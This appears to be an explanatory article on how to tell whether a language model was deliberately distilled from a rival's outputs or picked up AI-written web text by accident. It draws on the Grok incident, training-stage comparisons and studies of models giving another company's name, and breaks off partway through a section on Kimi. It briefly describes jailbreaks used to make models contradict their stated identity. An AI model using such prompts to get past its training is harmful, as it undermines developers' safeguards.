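# Telling deliberate distillation apart from web contamination by AI-written text

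## Two ways one model comes to resemble another

Large language models from different companies often share turns of phrase and refusals, and sometimes give the same account of who made them. There are two standard explanations. In distillation, a developer collects another model's outputs to train on them. In web contamination, a developer crawling the web for training data collects AI-written text without seeking it out. People have posted a great deal of such text since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The model whose history is in doubt is the subject model, and the model it may have learned from is the teacher.

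Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, became a test case in December 2023, a month after its debut. Jax Winterbourne, a user of the social network X, asked it to modify malware. Grok refused on the ground that the request "goes against OpenAI's use case policy", although OpenAI is a competitor whose policies do not apply to Grok. The Daily Dot reported that when another user asked how to complain about a redundant answer, Grok gave OpenAI's support address.

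Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, answered that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had accidentally picked some up in a large body of web data. His full statement, also carried by The Hindu, called the problem very rare, promised that future versions would not have it, and said that "no OpenAI code was used to make Grok". OpenAI posted a screenshot of the refusal with the words "We have a lot in common". Musk replied that OpenAI ought to know, since it had scraped X for its own training.

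Whether Babuschkin's account holds up depends on how developers build a chatbot and where another model's text can enter that process.

### Pre-training, post-training and distillation

Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage. The developer trains a neural network on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given and does not consistently answer questions as an assistant. xAI released Grok-1, the model behind its 2023 chatbot, in this form (*Open Release of Grok-1*, 2024). The release contains the model as it stood when pre-training ended in October 2023, before any fine-tuning for dialogue.

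In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers and then, usually, on feedback about which answers are better. Most of the manner that users recognise in a chatbot forms at this stage, including when it refuses and what it calls itself. Pre-training also contributes, because a base model trained on thousands of chatbot transcripts can already continue one convincingly.

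Distillation normally happens in post-training. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form. The developer starts with a student model S₀ and a list of prompts x₁ to x_N, sends each prompt to the teacher T, and records the answer yᵢ = T(xᵢ). Fine-tuning S₀ on the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) produces the distilled model S, which assigns a higher probability to the teacher's answers after the same prompts. Over many thousands of pairs, the student picks up the teacher's wording, and if the answers contain worked solutions, it can also pick up some of the teacher's ability to solve problems. Developers now routinely use distillation to transfer reasoning and instruction following. The Chinese company DeepSeek was suspected of distilling OpenAI's o1 model, which Fortune (2025) thought OpenAI might find hard to prove.

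This procedure requires only the teacher's answers, not its code or weights. So the assurance that Grok contained no OpenAI code, even if true, has no bearing on whether Grok was distilled from an OpenAI model.

The recipe is also the same regardless of who collected the pairs or why. If a stranger pastes a prompt and ChatGPT's answer into a forum and a crawler picks up the page, the subject model trains on the same words a distiller could have collected. The two cases differ in the amount and arrangement of the text. Someone distilling a model picks the prompts and gets a concentrated block of answers from one teacher, while a crawl brings in scattered answers from many models, mixed with much more human writing.

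### Why November 2022 is the boundary

Chatbots became dominant after ChatGPT's release, according to Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs*, and companies have kept training new models on freshly scraped text since then. Some of that text inevitably came from language models, according to Communications of the ACM. *SynthSentry* (2026), a proposal for detecting AI text in training collections, defines contamination by AI-written text as incidental, a by-product of models "publishing into corpora that later models consume". Contamination can also compound, since the model that wrote a page may itself have trained on AI-written pages.

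The boundary applies to when the developer collected the text. The date printed on a page is a less reliable guide. For *Frontier models need only one text*, a study of whether AI models can recognise who wrote a passage, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) needed texts that were certainly written by humans. They had to leave out some web snippets from before 2022 because AI-written summaries were attached to them.

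### What the web explanation covers in Grok's case

The dates of Grok-1's training data are consistent with web contamination by ChatGPT's output. In the Grok-1 model card, xAI described the data as the internet up to the third quarter of 2023, plus material from people it called AI Tutors. *Announcing Grok* (2023) implied an earlier cutoff, since it reported testing the model on a Hungarian school examination published at the end of May 2023, "after we collected our dataset". The two statements do not fully agree, but on either one the crawl continued for at least some months after ChatGPT's release, when users were already posting its refusals.

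Babuschkin's account also fits the problem being rare, if it was in fact rare, since a few stray passages in a huge crawl might well surface on only a few prompts. xAI plausibly did not know what was in its training data, since a month before the incident it had written that it could not rule out inadvertent training on benchmark questions found on the web.

Babuschkin's statement covered only the web data and left out post-training. According to the model card, xAI fine-tuned Grok-1 with extensive feedback from humans and from an earlier model, Grok-0. A courteous refusal that cites company policy is just the sort of behaviour that fine-tuning instils. ChatGPT's answers could have come in through the tutors or through a downloaded fine-tuning dataset. A user quoted by Wccftech offered roughly the dataset explanation at the time, remarking that most open-source models identify as ChatGPT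 because their makers trained them on GPT outputs. That passing comment was about other models and is not evidence about Grok, but the official account didn't address the possibility.

Wccftech itself leaned the other way, arguing that Grok was not simply a derivative of OpenAI's model because it had scored 59% on the Hungarian examination, behind only GPT-4 at 68%. This argument is weak because a model distilled from GPT-4 could also score somewhat below it, and a developer can do much of its own pre-training and still distil at the end.

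The release of Grok-1's weights also did not settle whether Grok's OpenAI-style refusals came from web text or deliberate distillation. Outsiders can test the base model for such refusals, and finding them would support the web explanation. But xAI did not release the fine-tuned chatbot that had produced the refusals, so outsiders cannot examine what post-training added.

On 30 April 2026, Musk testified in the lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models. Semafor's report, *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026), gives neither a date for the distillation nor a version of Grok, so Babuschkin may have been right about the first Grok while Musk was describing a later one. The admission establishes that xAI used distillation, but it does not settle what caused the refusals of December 2023.

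### The routes in between

One model can come to resemble another because its developer secretly queried the other model many times, or because a web crawl happened to pick up AI-written text. Arguments about such cases usually assume one of these two explanations, but there are at least four others. These others differ in whether the developer wanted AI-written text at all and whether it wanted text from a particular model.

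| Route | Usual stage | Did the developer seek AI text? | Did it target a particular teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web contamination | Pre-training | No | No |
| Annotators paste in chatbot answers | Post-training | No | No; the annotator picks the chatbot |
| A model rewrites web pages | Pre-training | Yes | Usually not; a cheap generator will do |
| Public chatbot dataset | Post-training | Yes | The compiler did; the developer may not have cared |
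| Training on a model that was itself distilled | Post-training | Yes | Yes, but not the original source |
| Distillation | Post-training | Yes | Yes |

Chatbot text can enter fine-tuning data without the developer intending it, because some of the annotators paid to write example answers save time by asking a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, reran a summarisation task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing marketplace. From keystroke records and a classifier for AI text, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot, and they were unsure how far the figure applies to other tasks.

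Crowd workers still submit AI-written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 38 of them to train machine-learning models. Forty-four had noticed AI-written answers. The true number is probably higher, since the more experienced researchers reported more of them and some respondents said careful prompting makes such answers hard to spot. Most of the 44 threw the answers out, but about one in seven kept them with no special treatment. The respondents were mainly academics, and the few who kept the answers may not be the ones training models, so the survey doesn't show how much chatbot text reaches a large company's fine-tuning data. It does make it plausible that some reaches any developer that buys human-written answers, including xAI, which uses tutors.

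Rewriting happens openly and on a far larger scale. Developers have a model turn ordinary web pages into tutorials, question lists or worked problems, then pre-train on the result. One such collection, Nemotron-CC, involved rephrasing two trillion tokens. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested how good the rewriting model has to be. They pre-trained small models on half rewritten and half original text and averaged their scores over twelve benchmarks. The average was 15.31 with a rewriting model of one billion parameters (tiny by current standards) and 14.76 with one of 27 billion, compared with 13.77 for the best ordinary web collection. A more elaborate prompt did benefit from a somewhat larger rewriting model, of four billion parameters. For their own 486-billion-token dataset, FinePhrase, they used a rewriting model of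 1.7 billion parameters.

A developer who wants rewritten pages therefore has little reason to query a rival's flagship model. The subject model may still sound like an assistant before post-training, because so much of its pre-training text consists of tidy explanations that an assistant wrote.

Public chatbot datasets come closest to distillation proper, because somebody queried a particular teacher and recorded the answers, exactly as in the formula above. But the collector may be a hobbyist or a university group, and the developer who later downloads the file may have picked it for its size or subject matter. How much blame the developer deserves is debatable. Who collected the pairs and why the developer chose them hardly matter for the subject model's behaviour, since the pairs are the same either way.

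If a developer distils model B, which itself learned from model A, the new model can pick up traits of A and so resemble the model of a company the developer never dealt with. Rawat and colleagues describe the lineages of current models as heavily entangled, so they had to train their own students to get cases with a known answer. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), a study of attribution from outputs alone, warns that close relatives of a teacher make it harder to name the exact one. In its experiments, further fine-tuning could also make an earlier source unrecoverable, so failing to find a teacher does not clear the developer.

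### Presence, route and intent

Concluding that a model was deliberately distilled means accepting three separate claims: that the teacher's text was in the training data, that it got there by a particular route, and that the developer meant it to be there. Each needs its own evidence. Babuschkin conceded that Grok's data contained ChatGPT's text, which the refusals made hard to deny. But his word was the only support for the claims that the text came from a web crawl and was included unintentionally. Many of Grok's critics also lacked evidence of route and intent when they treated the text's presence as proof of copying.

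Resemblance has become much easier to measure since then, which makes it more tempting to infer distillation from it. Desai and colleagues gave AI models stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 other models and asked which company's model had written each. The best guessers named the right company 98% of the time for texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but at most 35% of the time for the other eight companies. They usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. The researchers say this is "perhaps due to distillation", and they are right to say "perhaps", because the experiment shows only that the texts are alike. Every row of the table above could explain the likeness, though some explanations are more likely than others.

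Intent is also a matter of degree, and some cases fall between a pure accident and a plan to copy a rival. A company may know that its crawl is full of chatbot text and decide that filtering is not worth the cost. It may also buy fine-tuning data from a contractor without asking how the contractor produced it.

### What hangs on the answer

The difference matters most immediately for contracts. Companies restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. A developer accepts those terms by querying a model through an account, but not by crawling a web page where someone else has pasted the model's answer. Semafor describes distillation as common in the industry but less and less accepted, and reports that the US government has accused China of industrial espionage over it.

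Credit is also in dispute. A small laboratory that matches a large one at a fraction of the cost may have found a better method, or it may have cheaply acquired abilities that another company paid to develop, which is the scenario that worries Rawat and colleagues. AI text in the training data does not by itself show which happened. In the rewriting experiments, a bigger generator did no better, so the gains cannot have come from the generator's exceptional ability. They seem to have come from the format of the text.

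The route also affects how deep the resemblance is. Stray web text can plausibly teach a model a stock refusal or the wrong company's name and little else. Thousands of worked solutions from one teacher can change how well the model reasons, though they don't always improve it. Of the 24 students that Rawat and colleagues distilled on mathematics and reasoning prompts, five did no better than the models they started from.

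## What each explanation predicts, and how much AI text the web supplies

Distillation and web contamination can teach a model much the same sentences, but at different stages of training, from different mixtures of chatbots and after different delays. Training on a downloaded public chatbot dataset leaves a third pattern. The table shows what to expect if a single explanation accounts for a trait.

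| | Distillation | Web contamination | Public chatbot dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage where the trait appears | Post-training; weak or absent in the base model | Pre-training; the base model already has it | Post-training; weak or absent in the base model |
| Which chatbot the model resembles | One teacher, including habits other chatbots lack | Chatbots in general, the most popular above all | Whichever one the compiler queried, often an old version |
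| Timing | Possible within weeks of the teacher's release | After people have posted the text and a crawler has found it | After the dataset's publication |
| Skills as well as style | Often, if the answers contain worked solutions | Probably little beyond phrasing and stock statements | Depends on what the file contains |
| Unrelated developers' models | No reason to share the trait | Should share it if their crawls are equally recent | Should share it if they used the same file |

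The last row is a control that accusers often leave out. If a dozen unrelated models with similar data cutoffs use the same odd phrase, its presence in a thirteenth says little about that developer. (They could all have distilled the same popular teacher, but that needs its own evidence.)

The distillation and dataset columns match on stage and may well match on skills, so testing either will rarely separate the two explanations. Likeness and timing can separate them. If a model resembles a version of the teacher that is newer than any public dataset, its developer can't have got that resemblance from a download. A sudden gain in the teacher's particular strengths supports distillation, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it, since some distilled models do not improve.

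### The likelihood ratio

Almost any of these traces could turn up under more than one explanation. What matters is how much more probable it is under one than under another, which is the likelihood ratio. For a piece of evidence E, with D for distillation and W for web contamination,

LR = P(E | D) / P(E | W)

Here P(E | D) is the probability of finding the evidence if the developer distilled the teacher. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither D nor W. A ratio of 4 makes the odds of D against W four times what they were before.

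In a hypothetical example, a trait is strong in a model's assistant version but missing from its base model. If the assumed probabilities of this pattern are 0.8 under distillation, 0.2 under web contamination and 0.8 if the developer used a public chatbot dataset, the likelihood ratio for distillation is 4 against web contamination but only 1 against the dataset.

Suppose the investigator began by giving distillation by secret querying a 20% chance, web contamination 50% and the downloaded dataset 30%. Multiplying each by the probability of the evidence under that explanation gives 0.16, 0.10 and 0.24. Dividing these by their total, 0.50, gives 32%, 20% and 48%. Web contamination has gone from the most likely explanation to the least likely, and the downloaded dataset is now the most likely. An investigator who considered only web contamination and distillation would have concluded that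 distillation was the more likely explanation.

Likelihood ratios from different pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the evidence is independent given each explanation. A model's stock refusals and its use of another company's name may both come from the same few thousand training examples, in which case counting them as two findings would overstate the evidence.

The harder number to supply is usually P(E | W), because it depends on what the web contained when the developer crawled it.

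### Comparing a base model with its assistant version

When a developer has released both versions of a model, anyone with enough computing power can find out roughly where in training a trait arose.

1. Fix the trait in advance, for example a phrase or a habit of opening answers in a certain way. Write prompts that leave room for it without containing it.
2. Give both versions the prompts as plain text. Then give the assistant version the same prompts in its own chat format, with the markers that show whose turn it is.
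3. Sample many continuations of each prompt, or read off the probability that each version assigns to the words in question.
4. Repeat the test on a base model from before ChatGPT, to see how often the trait occurs without any chatbot text in training.

If the base model shows the trait about as strongly as the assistant does, pre-training is enough to explain it. If the assistant shows the trait but the base model doesn't, post-training supplied it.

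Šekrst (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Who Put the I in AI?* to find out where chatbots' statements about themselves come from. The paper mainly studied the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose developers have published its intermediate stages. One test measured the probability that the model would continue "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings". The probability was 0.0013 for the base model, after four trillion tokens of pre-training, and 0.25 after fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues. The share of longer continuations in which the model referred to itself as an AI rose from 1.8% to 31.1%.

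Because the training text is public, Šekrst could also search it for the cause. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a public corpus that approximates OLMo 2's pre-training data, and 2,664 times per billion in the fine-tuning mixture. Šekrst had expected the base model to pick up this way of speaking from chatbot-era web text, but it did not.

The experiment also showed two ways to get the comparison wrong. The first is to give the base model a prompt that calls for a chatbot. Of the 765 times the base model spoke as an AI during pre-training, 74% were in response to prompts that began a story about a chatbot, so such prompts may draw assistant-like text from any base model that has read about assistants. The second is to test the finished assistant only in plain text. Without its chat format, OLMo 2's rate of speaking as an AI fell from 33.8%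 to 5.2%, so an investigator could easily miss a trait that users see in chat.

These results come from a small model and mostly concern one family of phrases. The training data of a larger model trained on the web of 2026 will contain far more chatbot text, and its base version may behave differently. Even a clear result shows only the stage of training at which a model picked up the phrases. OLMo 2's fine-tuning mixture is public, so another developer's model could have learned the same phrases from it in post-training without anyone secretly querying a chatbot.

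### Why a "base" model may not be one

The comparison also assumes that the base model was trained only on ordinary pre-training text, which is now often false. Many developers add a stage called mid-training, which *A Survey on LLM Mid-training* (2025) describes as a bridge between pre-training and post-training. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from a curated blend that often includes instruction data (prompts paired with answers). Developers may release the result as a base model, and users have no simple way to tell whether a base model has been through this stage.

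What a model learns at this stage can last through later fine-tuning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) trained a base model on a further 100 billion tokens, once with records of AI agents carrying out tasks and once without them. After identical fine-tuning, the version trained on the records scored 3.0 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 6.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line. If a teacher model had written such records, the "base" model could have acquired some of the teacher's skill before post-training began.

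So finding a trait in a recent base model does not rule out distillation by its developer. The trait's absence is more informative, because teacher text added in mid-training would tend to make the trait appear already in the base model.

A clean model for the fourth step of the procedure is also hard to find. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses OpenAI's old davinci-002 because nobody can rule out that newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, learned from other models' outputs. It compares davinci-002 to steel made before nuclear testing, which scientists value because it is free of fallout. Šekrst used Pythia, a family of models trained on a corpus assembled before chatbot transcripts were common. In 42,500 continuations, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model referred to itself as an AI 62 times, and on inspection all 62 were accidents of wording.

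A developer could run a much better test on its own data by training the model twice, once with the AI-written text left in and once with it removed. This would show directly whether the web could have produced a disputed trait, but it would be expensive, and outsiders could not do it for a private crawl. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a similar design to study how reading about AI affects a model's later conduct. It compared two corpora of 550 billion tokens, one with its natural share of writing about AI and one with that writing removed by a blocklist, which caught 9.3% of the pre-training data.

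### Choosing a test by the access available

Most people who have to judge a case have much less than that to work with.

| Access | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Asking the model who made it; comparing its wording, formatting and refusals with those of possible teachers; probing how recent its knowledge is | The developer's hidden instructions can change the answers |
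| Token probabilities | Measuring how familiar the model finds particular texts | Many services withhold them or return only a few per token |
| Downloadable weights | Probabilities for any text, with no hidden instructions; the base-versus-assistant comparison | The developer may have released only one version |
| An earlier version of the subject model | Measuring what became more familiar between versions | The earlier version may have learned from the same teacher |
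| The teacher's account logs | Counting and dating the queries behind a suspected collection | Only the teacher's owner has them, and they record collection, not training |

Tests that use token probabilities rely on loss, the average negative log-probability per token that a model assigns to a text, which is lower for more familiar text. A membership test uses loss, or a measure derived from it, to judge whether a text was in the training data. Chatbot prose is so regular that most models predict it easily whether or not they were trained on it, so low loss alone doesn't show that it was in the training data. Testers can use an earlier version of the subject model as a reference and compare how much loss has fallen since then on the teacher's answers and on other text of similar difficulty.

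An investigator with only chat access can study likeness and timing but can learn very little about stage. Many public accusations rest on this kind of access, so their strength depends heavily on how much of the same likeness AI text on the web would have produced anyway.

### How much of the web is AI-written

The early evidence was indirect. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, described FineWeb, its collection of 15 trillion tokens for pre-training. The text came from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web that many developers use. Hugging Face's researchers counted seven expressions that ChatGPT favours, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". The frequency of these expressions was roughly constant up to a snapshot from spring 2023 and then rose steeply.

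People use these expressions too, and many of ChatGPT's answers contain none of them, so the count shows when the change happened but not how large it was. The researchers made the count because models trained on the latest snapshots were doing unusually well, and they wondered whether chatbot text was part of the reason. They could not establish that it was, but the possibility is a reason to treat the table's entry on web contamination and skills as tentative.

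Later studies used detectors, which are programs that estimate from patterns of wording whether a model wrote a text. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled new web pages from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They took the oldest archived copy of each page and ran its longest English paragraph through Pangram v3, a commercial detector they chose after testing four. The detection rate of Binoculars, one of the other three, fell by 11 percentage points when the same text was embedded in a web page's code. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from essentially none before ChatGPT.

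A crawler also collects old pages, so the share in a whole crawl is lower. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. It scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) using Open Pangram, a freely available detector from the same company. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages scored at least 0.2, the study's threshold for counting a page.

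Among the pages in that snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. The match with Dolezal and colleagues' figure is partly luck, because theirs covers sites that were new in mid-2025, while the 35% covers several years of pages still online in July 2026. The Pew Research Center also warns in the study's methodology that only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random selection.

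The share varies widely by type of site. In the 2026 snapshots, Bestvater and colleagues flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. A developer who favours academic and official sources will collect much less AI text than one who takes everything.

### Why the estimates differ

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, reported much higher estimates from the same archive. They examined 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots and estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by a model. For English pages alone, the figure was 32.8%. They criticise the Pew study for reporting the share of pages that one detector flagged without correcting for the detector's mistakes.

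The simplest form of that correction is easy to do by hand. Let f be the share of pages flagged, a the share of human pages that the detector flags by mistake and s the share of AI pages that it catches. If p is the true share of AI pages, then f = s·p + a·(1 − p), and so

p = (f − a) / (s − a)

For the Pew figures, f is 0.10. Before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1% of pages, presumably in error, so a is about 0.01. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram catches about 72.5% of fully AI-written English text in tests that exclude its training data. These values give p = 0.09 / 0.715, or about 13%.

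Missed pages therefore explain only a small part of the gap between 10% and 32.8%. Some of the rest probably comes from which pages each team counted. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about four in ten, and stripped menus and other clutter from the rest. They also seem to have set the detector to flag pages more readily, since it flagged 4.5% of their English-only pages from before 2022, compared with roughly 1% in the Pew sample. Their statistical model is meant to correct for these false positives, but a correction that large depends on accurate estimates of the detector's error rates.

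The two studies agree on which domains have the most and least AI text. Visokay and colleagues also found the most on .com pages (29.5%) and the least on .edu and .gov (about 6%). They found less on sites that many other sites link to, with 11.6% in the most central group and 27.5% in the least central. Until someone reconciles the studies' totals, it makes sense to run any calculation with both 10% and about 24% and check whether the conclusion holds for both.

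The date of the crawl matters more than the choice between these studies. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of AI pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. For the first half of 2023, when xAI was probably still gathering data for Grok-1, Bestvater and colleagues flagged 1.6% of .com pages, compared with about 1.1% before ChatGPT. Babuschkin's remark that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs was an exaggeration for that period. But an extra half a percent of a one-trillion-token crawl is still around five billion tokens, enough to contain some refusals.

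Developers can also reduce the amount of AI text they take from the web. Microsoft (2026) reports that it pre-trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated data. Bouchard reports in *Microsoft Says MAI-Thinking-1 Was Not Distilled From Another LLM* that the company filtered AI-generated content out of its sources and excluded Hugging Face from its crawl because it could not trust the content there. Excluding Hugging Face makes sense because a crawler that visits a site hosting chatbot datasets can add them to the pre-training data without anyone choosing to include them.

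If a model with such a history still resembled one particular teacher, web contamination would be a weaker explanation than usual, but still a possible one, because filters miss some AI text. Open Pangram misses more than a quarter of fully AI-written English text and, in Visokay and colleagues' tests, nearly two-thirds of AI text in other languages.

### Chat transcripts on the web

The AI text that detectors count includes product descriptions and blog posts, which contain a chatbot's prose but don't show it responding to a user. Conversations with chatbots also reach the web. In 2025, search engines indexed large numbers of Grok chats that users had shared by link. These pages contain both the prompt and the answer, and other crawlers can usually read any page that a search engine can index.

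Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI text on the web consists of chatbot transcripts. The prevalence studies do not count them separately, but the rarity of "as an AI language model" in Dolma suggests that the share was small when that corpus was compiled. The share matters for P(E | W) because transcripts teach a model another chatbot's refusals or name better than blog posts do.

### Volume against concentration

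A rough calculation shows how the web's supply compares with what a distiller might collect. Take a new crawl of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb, and suppose that 10% of it is AI-written. (FineWeb itself has a lower share, because most of its snapshots are older than ChatGPT.) That makes

0.10 × 15 trillion = 1.5 trillion tokens

For the distiller, take 16 million exchanges, the number that Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of drawing from its Claude models, and assume 1,000 tokens for each:

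16 million × 1,000 = 16 billion tokens

The web supplies about 94 times as much. With 24% in place of 10%, it supplies 225 times as much.

The ratio of 94 could change for several reasons. The studies count pages, not tokens, and AI-written pages may be longer or shorter than average. Exchanges in which a model reasons at length or works through a task can run to many thousands of tokens, and at 10,000 tokens each the ratio falls to about 9. The web's AI text also comes from many models. If one teacher wrote a tenth of it, which is also an assumption, the crawl would contain 150 billion tokens from that teacher, about nine times the distiller's collection at 1,000 tokens per exchange. The web would still supply more text if either longer exchanges or the teacher's smaller share applied alone, but the two amounts would be about equal if both applied.

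Even so, the smaller collection can have the larger effect on how the assistant behaves, partly because it can make up a large share of the training stage in which the developer uses it. Sixteen billion tokens would be about 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token pre-training run. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* used a full fine-tuning stage of 100 billion tokens and a shorter version of 33 billion, and the same collection would make up 16% of the full stage and nearly half of the short one. It would also come from a single teacher, so its examples would reinforce the same habits instead of averaging out across many chatbots. Finally, it would come late in training, with less text after it to dilute what the model had learned.

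The position of the teacher's words in the training data also matters. Fine-tuning data puts them in the assistant's turn, where the finished chatbot writes its replies. On the web, they often appear within someone's account of what a chatbot said.

Šekrst's counts show how strong the combined effect can be. Multiplying the rates by the sizes of the two collections gives about 730 occurrences of "as an AI language model" in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens and about 1,700 in the fine-tuning mixture, which is some 4,000 times smaller. Although the totals are fairly close, OLMo 2 regularly produced such phrasing only after the fine-tuning.

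Dolezal and colleagues likewise expect AI text on the web to affect pre-training but largely not post-training, because developers mostly use newly generated data for the later stages. This reasoning holds for web text, but another company's model may well have generated the new data. The amount of AI text on the web is therefore a weak defence for a developer when a trait appears only in the assistant version. It is a much stronger defence when the base model already shows the trait and the developer can document that the base model's training included no instruction data.

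## When a model gives another company's name or repeats its refusals

The easiest test of a model's history is to ask it what it is, which requires only chat access. People have used screenshots of wrong answers to accuse xAI, Moonshot and Anthropic of copying. But a model has no record of its own training to look up. It answers this question as it answers any other, by producing a likely continuation, and the most likely name depends on its training text and on whatever the service has added to the prompt.

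### How to ask

1. Send the question with no system prompt. (A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the user's message, and it often includes the model's name.) Check that the service isn't adding one of its own. A message of "hi" should register as about ten tokens at most, so a much higher count points to hidden text.
2. Use the developer's own service or run the weights yourself, then repeat the test through a second host.
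3. Mix direct questions ("Who are you?") with indirect ones, such as which company a museum label would credit. Include some messages that ask nothing, such as a bare greeting.
4. Repeat everything in several languages, including those of the developer and the suspected teacher.
5. Sample each prompt many times. Report the share of wrong names for each prompt and language, with the number of samples and the date.
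6. Put the same questions to unrelated models of about the same age. Also ask the subject model whether it is some invented chatbot, to see how readily it agrees to any name at all.

Small samples show very little about how often a model gives another company's name. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, asked who it was ten times in July 2026, answered Kimi six times and Claude four times. The 95% confidence interval for that 40% Claude rate is about 17% to 69%. In a larger test of the same model, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt got Claude's name in 7 of 48 answers, mostly from one phrasing of the question. Testing only that phrasing would have given a much higher rate, and leaving it out might have given a rate near zero.

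### The Spartacus study

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* as the first systematic study of these errors. One case that prompted it was Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek. Spark had appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, and when a user asked for technical details of its interface, it gave a link to OpenAI's. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and blamed training data that many developers share.

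The team collected identity questions from the internet and had a language model reword them, which gave them 77 questions. They put these to 27 models, and stopped questioning a model once it made a mistake. Seven models (25.93%) made one. The most common mistake was naming the wrong creator, which accounted for 63% of those observed. Spark made none, because by then it answered every identity question with the same prepared introduction.

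To find the cause, they compared each confused model with the model it had named. Both answered the same questions, and the team counted how often each used the various parts of speech. With pᵢ and qᵢ as the two models' frequencies for part of speech i, the distance between them is

d = √( Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² )

Two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart, which suggested that closely related models score as similar. The models that misidentified themselves differed markedly from the models they had named. Li and colleagues concluded that the misidentified models were separate from the ones they named, and that the wrong names were hallucinations, meaning fluent statements with no basis in fact.

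This is reasonable evidence against rebadging, where a company sells another company's model as its own, but poor evidence against distillation. A model distilled from ChatGPT is also a separate model and need not use nouns and verbs in ChatGPT's proportions. The study wasn't designed to catch secret copying, since it assumed that developers were acting in good faith. The measure was also unstable, as DeepSeek and Yi-34B, which come from different companies, looked alike on one set of questions and quite different on another. Calling the error a hallucination also doesn't explain why a model gives one company's name rather than another's.

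*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of error, treating it as a measure of distillation. The study used jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's training, to make eight models contradict their official identities. A model that learned a wrong name from web pages would also score highly on this measure.

### The 2026 sweeps

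Two surveys in 2026 covered many more models. For *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, the researcher had Claude send 32 prompts in English and Chinese to 102 models, about 5,700 calls in all, without a system prompt. A word search then picked out other models' names in the answers and any visible reasoning. The write-up gives the number of models that named another model at least once as 36 in one place and 38 in another. The survey excluded another 25 models because every available host inserted hidden instructions.

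A follow-up extended the test to 190 models, asking each one eight short questions in eight languages, five times per language, for a total of 320 answers per model. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Across all models and languages, the rate was about 8%. It was lowest in English and highest in Japanese.

The rise from just over a third of models to 60% does not show that the problem was growing, because the chance of catching a model giving a wrong name at least once depends heavily on how many answers it gives. A model that gives a wrong name 1% of the time has a 43% chance of doing so at least once in 56 answers, roughly the number each model gave in the smaller sweep. In 320 answers, the chance is about 96% (1 − 0.99³²⁰).

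Most wrong answers named ChatGPT or Claude. For a while after its release, ChatGPT was nearly the only well-known AI assistant, so almost any model trained as an assistant might call itself ChatGPT. Later web crawls include many more chatbots, and the wrong names have become more varied. "ChatGPT" is therefore the least informative wrong name a model can give, which limits what anyone can infer from DeepSeek V3 calling itself ChatGPT.

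### Kimi as Claude, and Claude as Qwen

Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, can introduce itself as Claude when a user writes only "hi". In the smaller sweep, it gave another model's name in 39% of its answers. In the larger sweep, 95 to 100% of the wrong names given by K2.5 and two earlier versions, K2 and K2-0905, were Claude's.

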